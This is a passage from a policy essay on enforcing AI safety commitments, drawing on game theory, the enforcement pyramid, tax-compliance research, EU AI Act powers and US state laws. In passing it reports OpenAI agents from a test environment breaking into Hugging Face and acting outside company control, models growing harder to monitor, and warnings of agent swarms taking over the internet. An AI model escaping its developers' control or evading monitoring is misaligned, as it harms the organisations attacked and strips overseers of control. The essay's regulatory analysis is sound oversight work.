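| **A drops it** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Both companies would rather both keep the safeguard than both drop it. But A gets more by dropping it, whether B keeps it (8 instead of 6) or drops it (3 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both drop it and get 3. If companies reasoned this way and nothing else mattered, their promises would fail at once.

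A conditional cooperator also dislikes letting down a competitor that has kept its side. Suppose this feeling, or the bad publicity, costs A 3 points. If B keeps the safeguard, A now gets only 5 from dropping it and prefers to keep it. If B drops it, A still prefers to drop it too. Everything then depends on q, the probability A gives to B keeping its promise. A keeps the safeguard if

6q + 1(1 − q) ≥ 5q + 3(1 − q)

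which works out to q ≥ 2/3. A company can want to cooperate, suspect that its competitor probably will, and still drop the safeguard because it is only 60% sure.

The threshold falls if A loses less by being the only company to keep the safeguard. If A gets 2 points instead of 1 for keeping it alone, A needs to be only 50% sure that B will keep it too. At 3 points, A keeps the safeguard whatever it expects B to do. More competitors also make it less likely that all of them keep their promises. If A has five, each 90% likely to keep its promise independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is only 59%. If one defector is enough to put A at a disadvantage, A drops the safeguard even though it trusts each competitor.

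Developers have said much the same in public. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had also said he would support a pause, but none of the companies committed to going first. According to the Future of Life Institute, each call depended on other well-resourced companies stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

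This doesn't prove that conditional cooperation caused the erosion. A company that wanted to drop an expensive promise anyway would also blame its competitors, since that sounds better than blaming the cost. The difference should show if competitors adopt the safeguard, because a conditional cooperator should then restore it, while a company looking for an excuse should find another one. Anthropic has written down a rule that it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, although it won't necessarily delay a model to do it. Nobody has had much chance yet to see this rule applied.

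### Older industries that regulated themselves

Chemical companies tried self-regulation long before AI developers did. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association set up a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes on pollution, safety and communication with local residents. In its early years the programme had no outside verification and no real penalty for members that ignored the codes.

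King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members' factories reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than non-members' factories over about a decade, after allowing for size and industry. A likely explanation is that companies with poor records joined to improve their reputations and then did little, since nobody would expel them.

However, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership in the programme reduced accidents at chemical plants by more than half. Members seem to have kept the promises that were in their own interest. An accident destroys the company's own equipment and attracts press coverage, while most of the harm from slow pollution falls on other people.

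The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safe development, is the nearest equivalent to Responsible Care in AI. Its six members had the six highest scores in the study by Wang and colleagues, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Comparing these scores with the chemical companies' record, which looks much worse, is unfair to the chemical companies. King and Lenox could measure emissions because American law made factories report them, whereas the AI scores come from documents that the companies chose to publish. A trade body that helps its members write such documents will raise their scores whether or not their models become any safer.

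In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when companies keep such promises. Their sample was American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves under a government programme. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they had joined under an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor record were the least likely to do so.

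The finding about competitors fits the payoff table, because inspections of B give A a reason to believe that B is keeping the safeguard. It also suggests that the White House commitments needed monitoring. The companies signed without being threatened, which Short and Toffel would count as a good start, but nobody then checked on any of them. Laws in California and the EU have since added some official scrutiny of published frameworks. If companies that comply poorly are also the worst at regulating themselves, voluntary commitments will help least with the companies regulators are most worried about.

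### Testing a rule on the cases

These cases suggest that a promise lasts if it is specific, if outsiders can see whether the company keeps it, and if it either requires little of the company or is matched by competitors.

| Promise | Specific | Observable | Cheap or matched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe what models can do | Fairly | Yes | Cheap | All 16 companies did |
| Publish a framework by February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Cheap | Ten of the original 16 did, one as a draft |
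| Publish a report on each major release | No date | Yes | Cheap | Google's came weeks late |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | No | Yes | Cheap | Several programmes left out jailbreaks |
| Protect model weights | No | Hardly | Neither | 11 of 16 showed no evidence of it |
| Keep Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Yes | Partly | Affordable and partly matched | In force since May 2025 |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind | Unclear thresholds | Partly | Neither | Four companies weakened or voided it |

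The rule fits these cases reasonably well. When a promise was vague and easy to keep, companies followed its wording but missed much of its purpose. They changed the wording of promises that were burdensome and that competitors had not matched.

Mistral and Zhipu don't fit the rule well. More than two years after Seoul, neither had published a framework, even though a framework is easy to write, anyone can see whether it exists, and most of the other signatories had published theirs. For Mistral, publishing a framework may be harder than drafting one. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, and a framework full of danger thresholds would contradict them. But this explanation fits the rule only if we change what counts as "easy", and a rule that can be adjusted like that after the event explains less than it seems to.

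The autumn pauses don't fit the rule neatly either. Nobody would have expected them under the rule, since they were costly and competitors didn't match them. But the rule is about promises, and neither company had clearly promised to stop.

Seven rows are also very few, and the rule came from those same cases. Anthropic's announcement of 30 November offers a better test, because the outcome is still unknown. The six-week delay is specific and nearly over, so the rule predicts that Anthropic will keep it, although outsiders may have trouble confirming when training starts. The 14-day wait is specific too, but it happens inside the company, where an exception would be easy to make and hard to notice. The rule predicts that the halt on general releases will erode first, because it is expensive, no competitor has matched it, and Anthropic alone decides when its filters have improved enough. If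 the halt lasts for months while competitors release new models, and ends only after outside testers confirm that the filters are better, the rule is wrong about at least one important promise.

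## Escalation: cooperation first, with sanctions in reserve

When a company drops a voluntary commitment, a regulator can do little about it. But punishing every lapse requires expensive prosecutions, and a company fined for an honest mistake may stop cooperating. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite recommended starting with persuasion and moving to harsher sanctions only when persuasion fails.

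### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite drew the regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is the base because the regulator should use it most often. The levels above it are warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the top, its permanent loss.

Suppose an inspector finds a factory machine without a safety guard. She explains the danger and agrees with the company on a date for fitting one. If the guard is still missing on that date, she sends a formal warning, and if the company ignores it, she seeks a fine. Once the company fits the guard, she goes back to persuasion.

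Ayres and Braithwaite started with persuasion partly because it is cheap, but more importantly because a regulator rarely knows at first why a company has broken a rule. One factory owner may have misunderstood it, while another may have ignored it because machine guards slow down production. Both will probably give the same excuse, so the inspector learns more from what they do after her first visit.

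They thought persuasion works because the company knows what will follow if it refuses, so they weren't calling for leniency. They expected that a regulator with a severe sanction in reserve would seldom need to use it. This makes the theory hard to test against enforcement records, because a regulator that never prosecutes may have an effective threat or may be afraid to prosecute.

### Scholz's enforcement game

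Ayres and Braithwaite took much of their reasoning from the political scientist John Scholz, who in 1984 described enforcement as a game between a company and a regulator. The company can comply in good faith or evade the rules. The regulator can be flexible, overlooking trivial breaches and giving the company time to fix others, or it can punish every breach it finds. The numbers below are invented, but their ranking follows Scholz's argument.

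| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator punishes every breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies in good faith** | Company 4, regulator 4 | Company 0, regulator 6 |
| **Company evades** | Company 6, regulator 0 | Company 1, regulator 1 |

If the company and the regulator meet only once, the company does better by evading, whether the regulator cooperates (6 instead of 4) or punishes (1 instead of 0). The regulator does better by punishing, partly because a company that has openly disclosed its faults is easy to prosecute. Both therefore end up with 1, although each would have received 4 if both had cooperated.

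Repeated meetings can change this. Suppose that after each round there is a probability w of another, and that the regulator punishes the company in every later round once it has caught it evading. A single evasion gains the company 2 points and costs it 3 in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is w/(1 − w). If the regulator detects an evasion with probability d, complying pays when

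3d · w/(1 − w) ≥ 2

If detection is certain, this requires w to be at least 0.4. With w at 0.9, the company expects nine more rounds, and a detection chance of about 7% is enough. The earlier example of a developer facing a single fine needed 50%. The chance can be much lower here because the company risks losing many rounds of cooperation.

Cooperation collapses if the company doesn't expect to deal with the regulator for long, or if one evasion is worth a great deal.

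| Gain from one evasion | Later rounds expected | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 7% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 20 | 9 | 74% |
| 20 | 1 | Even certain detection is not enough |

Frontier developers don't fit neatly into the table. There are few of them and they will deal with the same regulators for years, which favours cooperation. But one model can be worth so much that a developer might accept years of hostile inspections to release it first.

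Punishing a company forever is also a poor policy, because it leaves the company no reason to reform. Scholz favoured tit for tat, in which each side copies the other's last move. A company that evades once and then returns to compliance gets 0 instead of 4 in the next round, and then the regulator is flexible again. If detection is certain, w now has to be at least 0.5, so forgiveness slightly weakens the deterrent.

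Tit for tat can also go wrong through a misunderstanding. Suppose a developer reports an incident late because its staff misread the rules, and the regulator takes this for concealment and imposes a fine. The developer's lawyers then stop it from volunteering anything, which seems to confirm the regulator's suspicion. Both are stuck with a payoff of 1 until one of them makes a generous move.

The regulator is also tempted to prosecute a company over something the company volunteered, because doing so earns the regulator 6 instead of 4 for that round. If a developer were fined for handing over its notes on an old near miss, its competitors would keep their own notes to themselves. A regulator is likely to make this mistake if the politicians who oversee it judge it by this year's fines.

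### The Australian Taxation Office's version

In 1998 the Australian Taxation Office adopted a pyramid as its Compliance Model, after a task force studied businesses that deal in cash. One face shows taxpayers' attitudes and another shows how officials should respond.

| Taxpayer's attitude | ATO's response |
|---|---|
| Has decided not to comply | Use the full force of the law |
| Doesn't want to comply, but will if the ATO is watching | Deter by detection |
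| Tries to comply but doesn't always succeed | Help |
| Is willing to comply | Make it easy |

Under the model, officials should ask why someone has not complied before choosing a response. A builder who keeps no record of cash jobs might first get a visit about bookkeeping. If the records are no better a year later, officials audit the builder and may then prosecute.

The social psychologist Valerie Braithwaite, whose research shaped the model, treated these attitudes as postures that a person can change, so an official who responds badly can push a taxpayer up the pyramid. She also described a posture called game-playing, which fits large companies well. A game-player looks for the most favourable reading of the law. Persuasion is of little use with such a company, because it can honestly say that it already follows the rules as it reads them.

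The ATO did not always follow its own model. It at first allowed the deductions claimed by the scheme investors Murphy studied, and many of them felt that it then went straight to punishment.

### Tests of the theory

Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker (2009), in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement*, asked Australian businesses about their dealings with the national competition and consumer regulator. They separated two ideas that Ayres and Braithwaite had combined. The first was tit for tat, where the regulator is harsher after bad conduct and milder after good. The second was a restorative approach, where the regulator and the company discuss the harm and how to repair it.

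The results gave each idea modest support. Nielsen and Parker found little evidence that the regulator practised tit for tat with individual companies, but where it did, the companies' conduct seemed slightly better. The restorative approach was associated more with better attitudes towards the regulator than with better conduct. The data were companies' own accounts of past investigations, so companies that were satisfied with the outcome may have described both the regulator and themselves too favourably.

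Another study suggests why tit for tat is hard to find in practice. Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk (2009) studied inspectors at the Dutch food safety authority and found that they differed over how strictly to treat the same situation. Businesses also tended to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors meant to be. An AI regulator that deals with a handful of developers can agree internally on a response, but a developer's lawyers may still read a friendly question as an accusation.

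These studies are weak evidence for the full theory, since neither compared regulators with and without a severe sanction in reserve. The part most relevant to AI is the claim that persuasion depends on the threat behind it, and that claim rests largely on the game and on case studies.

### Missing steps and unusable sanctions

An enforcement pyramid can lack sanctions of middling severity. If the regulator can only send letters or shut a company down, the company knows that the regulator will tolerate a lot before shutting it down. At the extreme, a sanction is so drastic that nobody believes it will be used, as when a government threatens to close the only hospital in town over poor record-keeping.

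Christine Parker's *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006) describes a political version of this problem. A regulator needs the public to see breaches as serious. Otherwise, the companies it punishes can complain to politicians, who may cut the regulator's powers or budget. The regulator therefore learns to avoid conflict, even though it still has the legal power to impose sanctions.

In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), Robert Baldwin and Julia Black object to escalating slowly. When a single failure could be catastrophic, a regulator may have to start near the most severe sanctions. They add that a company may care more about its competitors than about the regulator, so escalation may make less difference than it does in the game. Both points apply to AI. For example, if a developer has lost control of a model that can break into other computers, the regulator should not start with gentle persuasion.

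### What the EU's AI Office can do

The AI Office has had something close to an enforcement pyramid since 2 August 2026. For a year before that, it had only the cooperative base. Providers of general-purpose models already had legal duties, such as telling the Commission when they were developing one of the most advanced models, but the AI Office could not compel anyone to answer its questions. It discussed with providers how they assess and reduce risks, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues.

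| Step | What the AI Office or the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Dialogue | Ask questions and suggest improvements |
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, with access that can include its source code |
| Article 93 | Require the provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Article 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

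These steps partly depend on each other. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the AI Office can carry out an evaluation if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, warns of a systemic risk, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm. The Office can appoint panel members to do the evaluation. Before the Commission fines a company, it has to give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The company can then go to the EU's Court of Justice.

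Article 101 sets the same cap, 3% of turnover, for breaching the main duties as for ignoring a request, refusing access, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Christoph incorrectly gives a cap of 1% for ignoring a request or refusing access. A lower cap would let a company with something serious to hide choose the smaller fine.

On paper, the Commission has several steps between a conversation and a recall, and it can set a fine anywhere below the cap. The AI Office still prefers dialogue. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes dialogues as "a first tool of choice" that the office would, if anything, intensify after August. It reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient.

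Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend this approach, and the year before August shows why it matters to have sanctions in reserve. The larger providers that hesitated to share information in March 2026, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported, may have been busy or unsure of the rules, but they also knew that the office could not yet punish them for withholding it.

### Turning a company's offer into a duty

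Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with a provider before requiring a measure. If the provider of one of the most advanced models offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

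Suppose the AI Office finds that a developer's test environment has a poorly secured internet connection. The developer offers to remove the connection and let an outside engineer check the new design every three months. If the Commission accepts, the developer avoids a long case and the public benefits from an earlier fix. The developer also can't drop the measure when a competitor does without it, which makes this different from the commitments that eroded after 2023.

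Letting the developer write the first draft is a weakness, because the developer knows its own systems better than the AI Office does and may offer something vague or something it had already planned. An offer to "strengthen monitoring" would close the case and leave the office with little to enforce. The offer in the example is better because an outsider could check whether the engineer had come. Christoph warns that if early dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the office wants to avoid confrontation.

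### The code of practice and increased trust

A provider can also earn lighter supervision in advance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its three chapters explain how a provider can meet its duties on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused.

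Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that sign the code get "increased trust". Other providers can expect more requests for information and have to supply more detail. The Commission can also take commitments in the code into account when it sets a fine. This resembles cooperative compliance in tax, but a Dutch company in horizontal monitoring had to show that its tax controls worked, while signing the code shows only that a company is willing to make promises.

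The first requests suggest that the AI Office trusts the companies that talk to it. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that not all providers had received a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. That is sensible if those companies had answered the same questions informally. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both signatories, and the Commission said it was in close contact with both in the same months that their models broke into other organisations' systems. A company can be open with a regulator without having control over its models, and the office has so far mostly rewarded openness.

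### The requests of August 2026

Published accounts disagree about when the AI Office first used its powers and on how many companies. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, Virkkunen said that the Commission had used these powers for the first time that week. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as Monday 24 August. Some reports, such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), give 1 September, which is the date of a later public statement by Virkkunen.

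Virkkunen said that more than 30 companies had received questions about copyright, and that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives a total of more than 30 companies across the United States, Europe and Asia. The two accounts are consistent if the developers asked about security were also asked about copyright. Mätzler supports this reading, writing that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Commission has not published a list of recipients.

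The security questions covered how developers protect a model from theft, by people or by an AI, and how they monitor its use after release. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and what developers do with their recommendations. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal requests. On copyright, the AI Office followed the pyramid closely, asking informally first and then making a formal demand of those that had not replied.

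Even the formal demand started gently, with a request titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one. Mätzler found the requests less simple than their title and calls the earlier supervision "very cooperative". His firm gains if providers think they need help, so he has some reason to stress how demanding the office has become.

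### From requests to possible investigations

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned the sanctions at the top of the pyramid on 11 September, after further reports of OpenAI's agents acting outside the company's control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

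The Commission followed its October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic with further questions. According to a November report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December both companies had replied to the Commission. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the AI Office had used the lowest formal one, the request for information,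 and had not publicly ordered a measure or imposed a fine.

This pace is reasonable for an ordinary breach but slow for a loss of control. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and the Commission was still collecting facts about it in the autumn. Baldwin and Black's objection would have been stronger if OpenAI's models had still been out of its control during those months. Because the immediate danger was apparently over, the office had time to establish what had happened before it accused anyone.

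### Whether the threat is credible

The AI Office employs more than 140 people. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen told the European Parliament that over 40 of them worked in the office's AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. According to the European Commission, the office can also call on the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts. Christoph reports that the campaign group Pour Demain considers the office's projected staffing inadequate and wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

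Whether 40 people are enough depends on what they try to do. Suppose that a thorough evaluation of one model takes eight specialists three months, and that half of the unit works only on evaluations. The unit could then evaluate ten models a year, nearly one for each of the twelve developers with published safety frameworks, but leading developers release several models a year. The other 20 people would have to read answers from more than 30 companies and handle incidents. The unit can probably investigate one or two large cases properly, but would struggle if five developers had serious incidents in the same quarter.

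The law is a second source of doubt. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a test environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the Commission lost that argument in court, a developer could do its riskiest work during pre-release testing, where the AI Office could not punish it. In Scholz's game, this is equivalent to a zero chance of detecting that kind of evasion, however many inspectors the office hires.

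Political support is uncertain too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation, because of the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow. An office in that position risks falling into Parker's trap. But there is also pressure for stronger enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was not at the level he would like. In November several civil society groups, with researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to back the full range of enforcement steps, up to fines and removal from the market. They also asked for the capacity to check companies' declarations about themselves.

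Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving groups like these a formal role. A public interest group would see everything the regulator sees and take part in its negotiations, so that officials who had grown too close to a company could not quietly settle with it. The AI Act's Advisory Forum is a weak version of this idea. It has a co-chair from a non-commercial organisation and heard about the office's enforcement work in November, but an update like that gives it much less information than reading OpenAI's replies would.

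The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, its law for online platforms, suggests that it will eventually go beyond requests, but slowly. It opened proceedings against X within months of the law applying to large platforms in August 2023. Its first fine under the law, €120 million against the same company, came in December 2025, about two years after the case began. A fine can still hurt a developer after two years, but by then the developer would have replaced the model several times, and the lead it gained by skipping a safeguard would have ended long before.

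A recall works faster, but many European businesses would lose a product they rely on, and the office would have to explain why the danger was worse than the disruption. The American export-control directive of June shows that a government can do this. For the EU, a more believable threat is to restrict one function, such as a model's ability to run code on outside systems, until the developer fixes a named fault. Regnier's list included restriction, and Article 93 allows it. Companies that heard only the word "recall" may have thought the Commission was bluffing.

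A simple test of whether the threat of fines works is already under way. Some of the companies that received copyright questions in August had ignored the same questions when the AI Office asked informally. If most of them have since answered, the power to fine has changed their behaviour without a fine, as the pyramid model predicts. If they have not, the office has to send the second request soon, because other providers will notice if it doesn't. It could publish how many of the 30 replied without naming them.

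### Three American state laws

American states have taken a different route, letting companies write their own rules and punishing breaches. Ayres and Braithwaite called a similar arrangement enforced self-regulation. In their version, a company drafts rules to suit its business, the regulator approves them or sends them back, and breaking an approved rule is an offence. They thought this would produce better rules than a distant official could write.

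California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, does not require a developer's safety framework to be approved. A large frontier developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons for the change. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

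New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which builds a small escalation into the statute. In practice, a developer that operates in both states will have to investigate incidents quickly enough to meet New York's deadline.

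Illinois's SB 315, which also starts in 2027, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, a requirement that California removed from its own bill. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits should raise the chance of finding a breach, since detection under the California law depends mostly on incident reports, whistleblowers and journalists.

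The fines are tiny for companies of this size. A developer just large enough to qualify would lose at most 0.2% of its annual revenue to a $1 million fine. For the hypothetical company with turnover of €20 billion, the EU's cap is about 600 times as high. None of the three laws gives the state a power comparable to the Commission's to take a model off the market. The fine would do little to deter a developer from skipping a test to release a valuable model a month early, although the prospect of a public lawsuit by a state attorney general, with documents and witnesses, might.

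Ayres and Braithwaite described a second pyramid that fits the states better, in which a government escalates against a whole industry. The government first lets companies regulate themselves, then moves to enforced self-regulation if that fails, and then to rules of its own. American policy has moved partway up this pyramid since 2023, from the White House commitments to California's binding frameworks and then to the audits in Illinois. Developers as a group have reason to take the small fines seriously, since a scandal under a mild law makes a stricter one easier to pass. But each company still has an incentive to leave protecting the industry's reputation to the others.

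### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as its first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that, at that level, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully, in addition to those against customer misuse, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

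OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those extra safeguards only if a model with high cyber capability could also act on its own over long periods, and its tests suggested this model could not. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no public penalty appears to have followed.

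OpenAI's reading may well be what its staff meant. But the company wrote the sentence, interpreted it, ran the test that determined whether it applied, and released the model. If California had required approval, an official could have asked what the sentence meant before OpenAI had a launch to defend. Contract law offers a less burdensome remedy, which is to read an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it. If a state applied that rule to safety frameworks, developers would have a reason to write clearly, though some would respond by promising less.

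The case also shows how few enforcement options California has. The attorney general could sue over a disputed sentence, for at most $1 million per violation, or take no visible action. An official with the AI Office's powers could have demanded the autonomy tests, had someone else repeat them, and accepted a binding offer from the developer to rewrite the sentence. From 2028 an auditor in Illinois may be able to examine the same kind of test, but by then the developer will have had two more years to decide how to word its framework.

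## How far the tax evidence applies to AI developers

Most of the evidence on audits, fairness and trust comes from taxpayers. A regulator that applies it to AI relies on an argument like this one:

1. Tax research shows what makes people and companies comply.
2. Frontier developers are like taxpayers in the ways that matter for compliance.
3. Regulators should therefore expect audits, fines, fair treatment and trust to affect developers as they affect taxpayers.

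The tax research itself is uneven, with better evidence for third-party information than for fair treatment. The likeness between developers and taxpayers is more doubtful, because it depends on at least six assumptions:

- An auditor can check whether someone has complied.
- The authority can put a breach right later.
- Audits are a small sample from millions of cases.
- Findings about individuals also hold for organisations.
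- The regulated don't race one another and can't easily leave.
- The authority doesn't depend on those it regulates.

If one of these assumptions is false, only the findings that rely on it are in doubt. For example, the small number of developers makes random selection for audits less useful, but it doesn't affect whether a hostile inspector makes engineers less open.

### Can an auditor check the answer?

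An accountant who knows the facts can usually work out a tax bill to the cent, but nobody can calculate whether a model is safe enough to release. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* points out that banks and nuclear plants have widely accepted measures of risk, such as how often a reactor's core is likely to suffer damage, while AI has none. Two competent examiners could read the same test results and disagree about the release. That uncertainty could leave a careful developer feeling unfairly punished and give a careless one a defence.

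Tax also involves judgement calls, such as how to price a patent that a company sells to its own subsidiary. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* accepts this but argues that tax rules are still more predictable than newer regulations, partly because companies can consult an established profession of tax accountants.

Many safety duties are procedural, which makes them much easier to check. An auditor can find out whether a developer ran a required test, on which version of the model, and whether it reported an incident within 15 days. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests making vaguer promises checkable by having companies name the person responsible for each decision, give dates and measurable figures, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop a model.

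A company can follow every procedure and still be unsafe. According to *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017), until the mid-1980s the examiners of American savings and loan associations, which lent mainly for housing, looked for technical breaches and had no authority to judge what the loans were worth. A separate group of supervisors did that, and the two groups communicated badly. An AI auditor who checked only for technical breaches could pass a developer that ran every required test badly. The tax evidence therefore applies best to duties such as running a test and reporting the result honestly. It helps much less in deciding whether the result justifies a release.

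### Can the authority put a breach right later?

A tax office that discovers evasion three years late can still collect the money with interest. It can also tolerate some evasion, since a country where people evade 5% of their tax still collects the other 95%.

A similar failure rate could be unacceptable for AI. Suppose that twelve developers each release three models a year and that the threat of punishment makes them run the required safety test 95% of the time. They would skip the test on about 18 models over ten years. If each of those models had a 1% chance of causing a severe accident, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 17%.

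A fine could not make up for the damage either. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents with the wrong goals could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. His warning may be too pessimistic, but even 1% of such a loss would exceed the €600 million maximum fine in the earlier example.

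This is a strong reason to check models before release. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes starting the checks before training, with a safety case like those for nuclear plants. A safety case is a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. Regulators could later decide whether the finished model may be released. Amodei has also called for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, and gave the US Federal Aviation Administration as an example (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

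However, developers can reverse many breaches. A developer can run a missed test late or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, though it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Requiring approval would also delay useful models that turn out to be harmless.

A check at release may also come too late. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that the most serious future risks will probably come from developers using unreleased models for their own research, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. The best time for a check is before the dangerous step, which may come months before release.

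The tax evidence is still relevant where developers need approval, because their applications would consist largely of their own test results. The regulator would need to know whether those results were complete, just as a tax office needs to know whether a return is complete.

### A few companies instead of millions of taxpayers

Tax offices can audit only a small sample of taxpayers, but a regulator could examine every frontier AI company. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts only three to six American companies at the frontier, and Belfield thought international rules could focus on five to ten companies worldwide.

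Bank supervision suggests how many staff this would take. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important bank holding companies. Teams of that size for six AI developers would total 90 to 120 people, more than twice the size of the AI Office's safety unit. Financial regulators usually charge the companies they supervise for this work, and frontier developers could afford to pay.

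The right people would be harder to find. Wills notes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that companies can pay far more than governments, though some specialists may prefer a public job with real authority. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. Brundage and colleagues find some encouragement in product safety, where enough demand for testing eventually produced qualified laboratories. But those laboratories and their standards took decades to develop.

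If a regulator examines every developer, detection depends mainly on how many breaches the examiners find, rather than on the audit rate. Kasper and Alm found that people declared less after an audit that missed something, and that result matters more for AI than most findings about audit rates.

The small number of AI developers also makes it hard to learn what works. Denmark could compare about 21,000 audited taxpayers with as many unaudited ones. Suppose a regulator randomly picked three of six developers for stricter audits, and only those three improved. That would be the clearest result possible, but if three of the six were going to improve anyway, the regulator would still have had a one in 20 chance of picking them. In practice, one unusual company could also spoil the comparison. A regulator could learn more by randomly choosing which tests to repeat within each company, since it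 would have many more cases to compare.

### Who decides inside a company

A plumber who hides cash income from the tax authority makes the decision, keeps the money and pays any fine. At an AI company, different people may do each of these. An executive might earn a bonus for launching on time, while the shareholders bear the fine two years later. The executive could then gain from skipping a safety test even when doing so is against the company's interests, and may have left by the time the regulator finds out.

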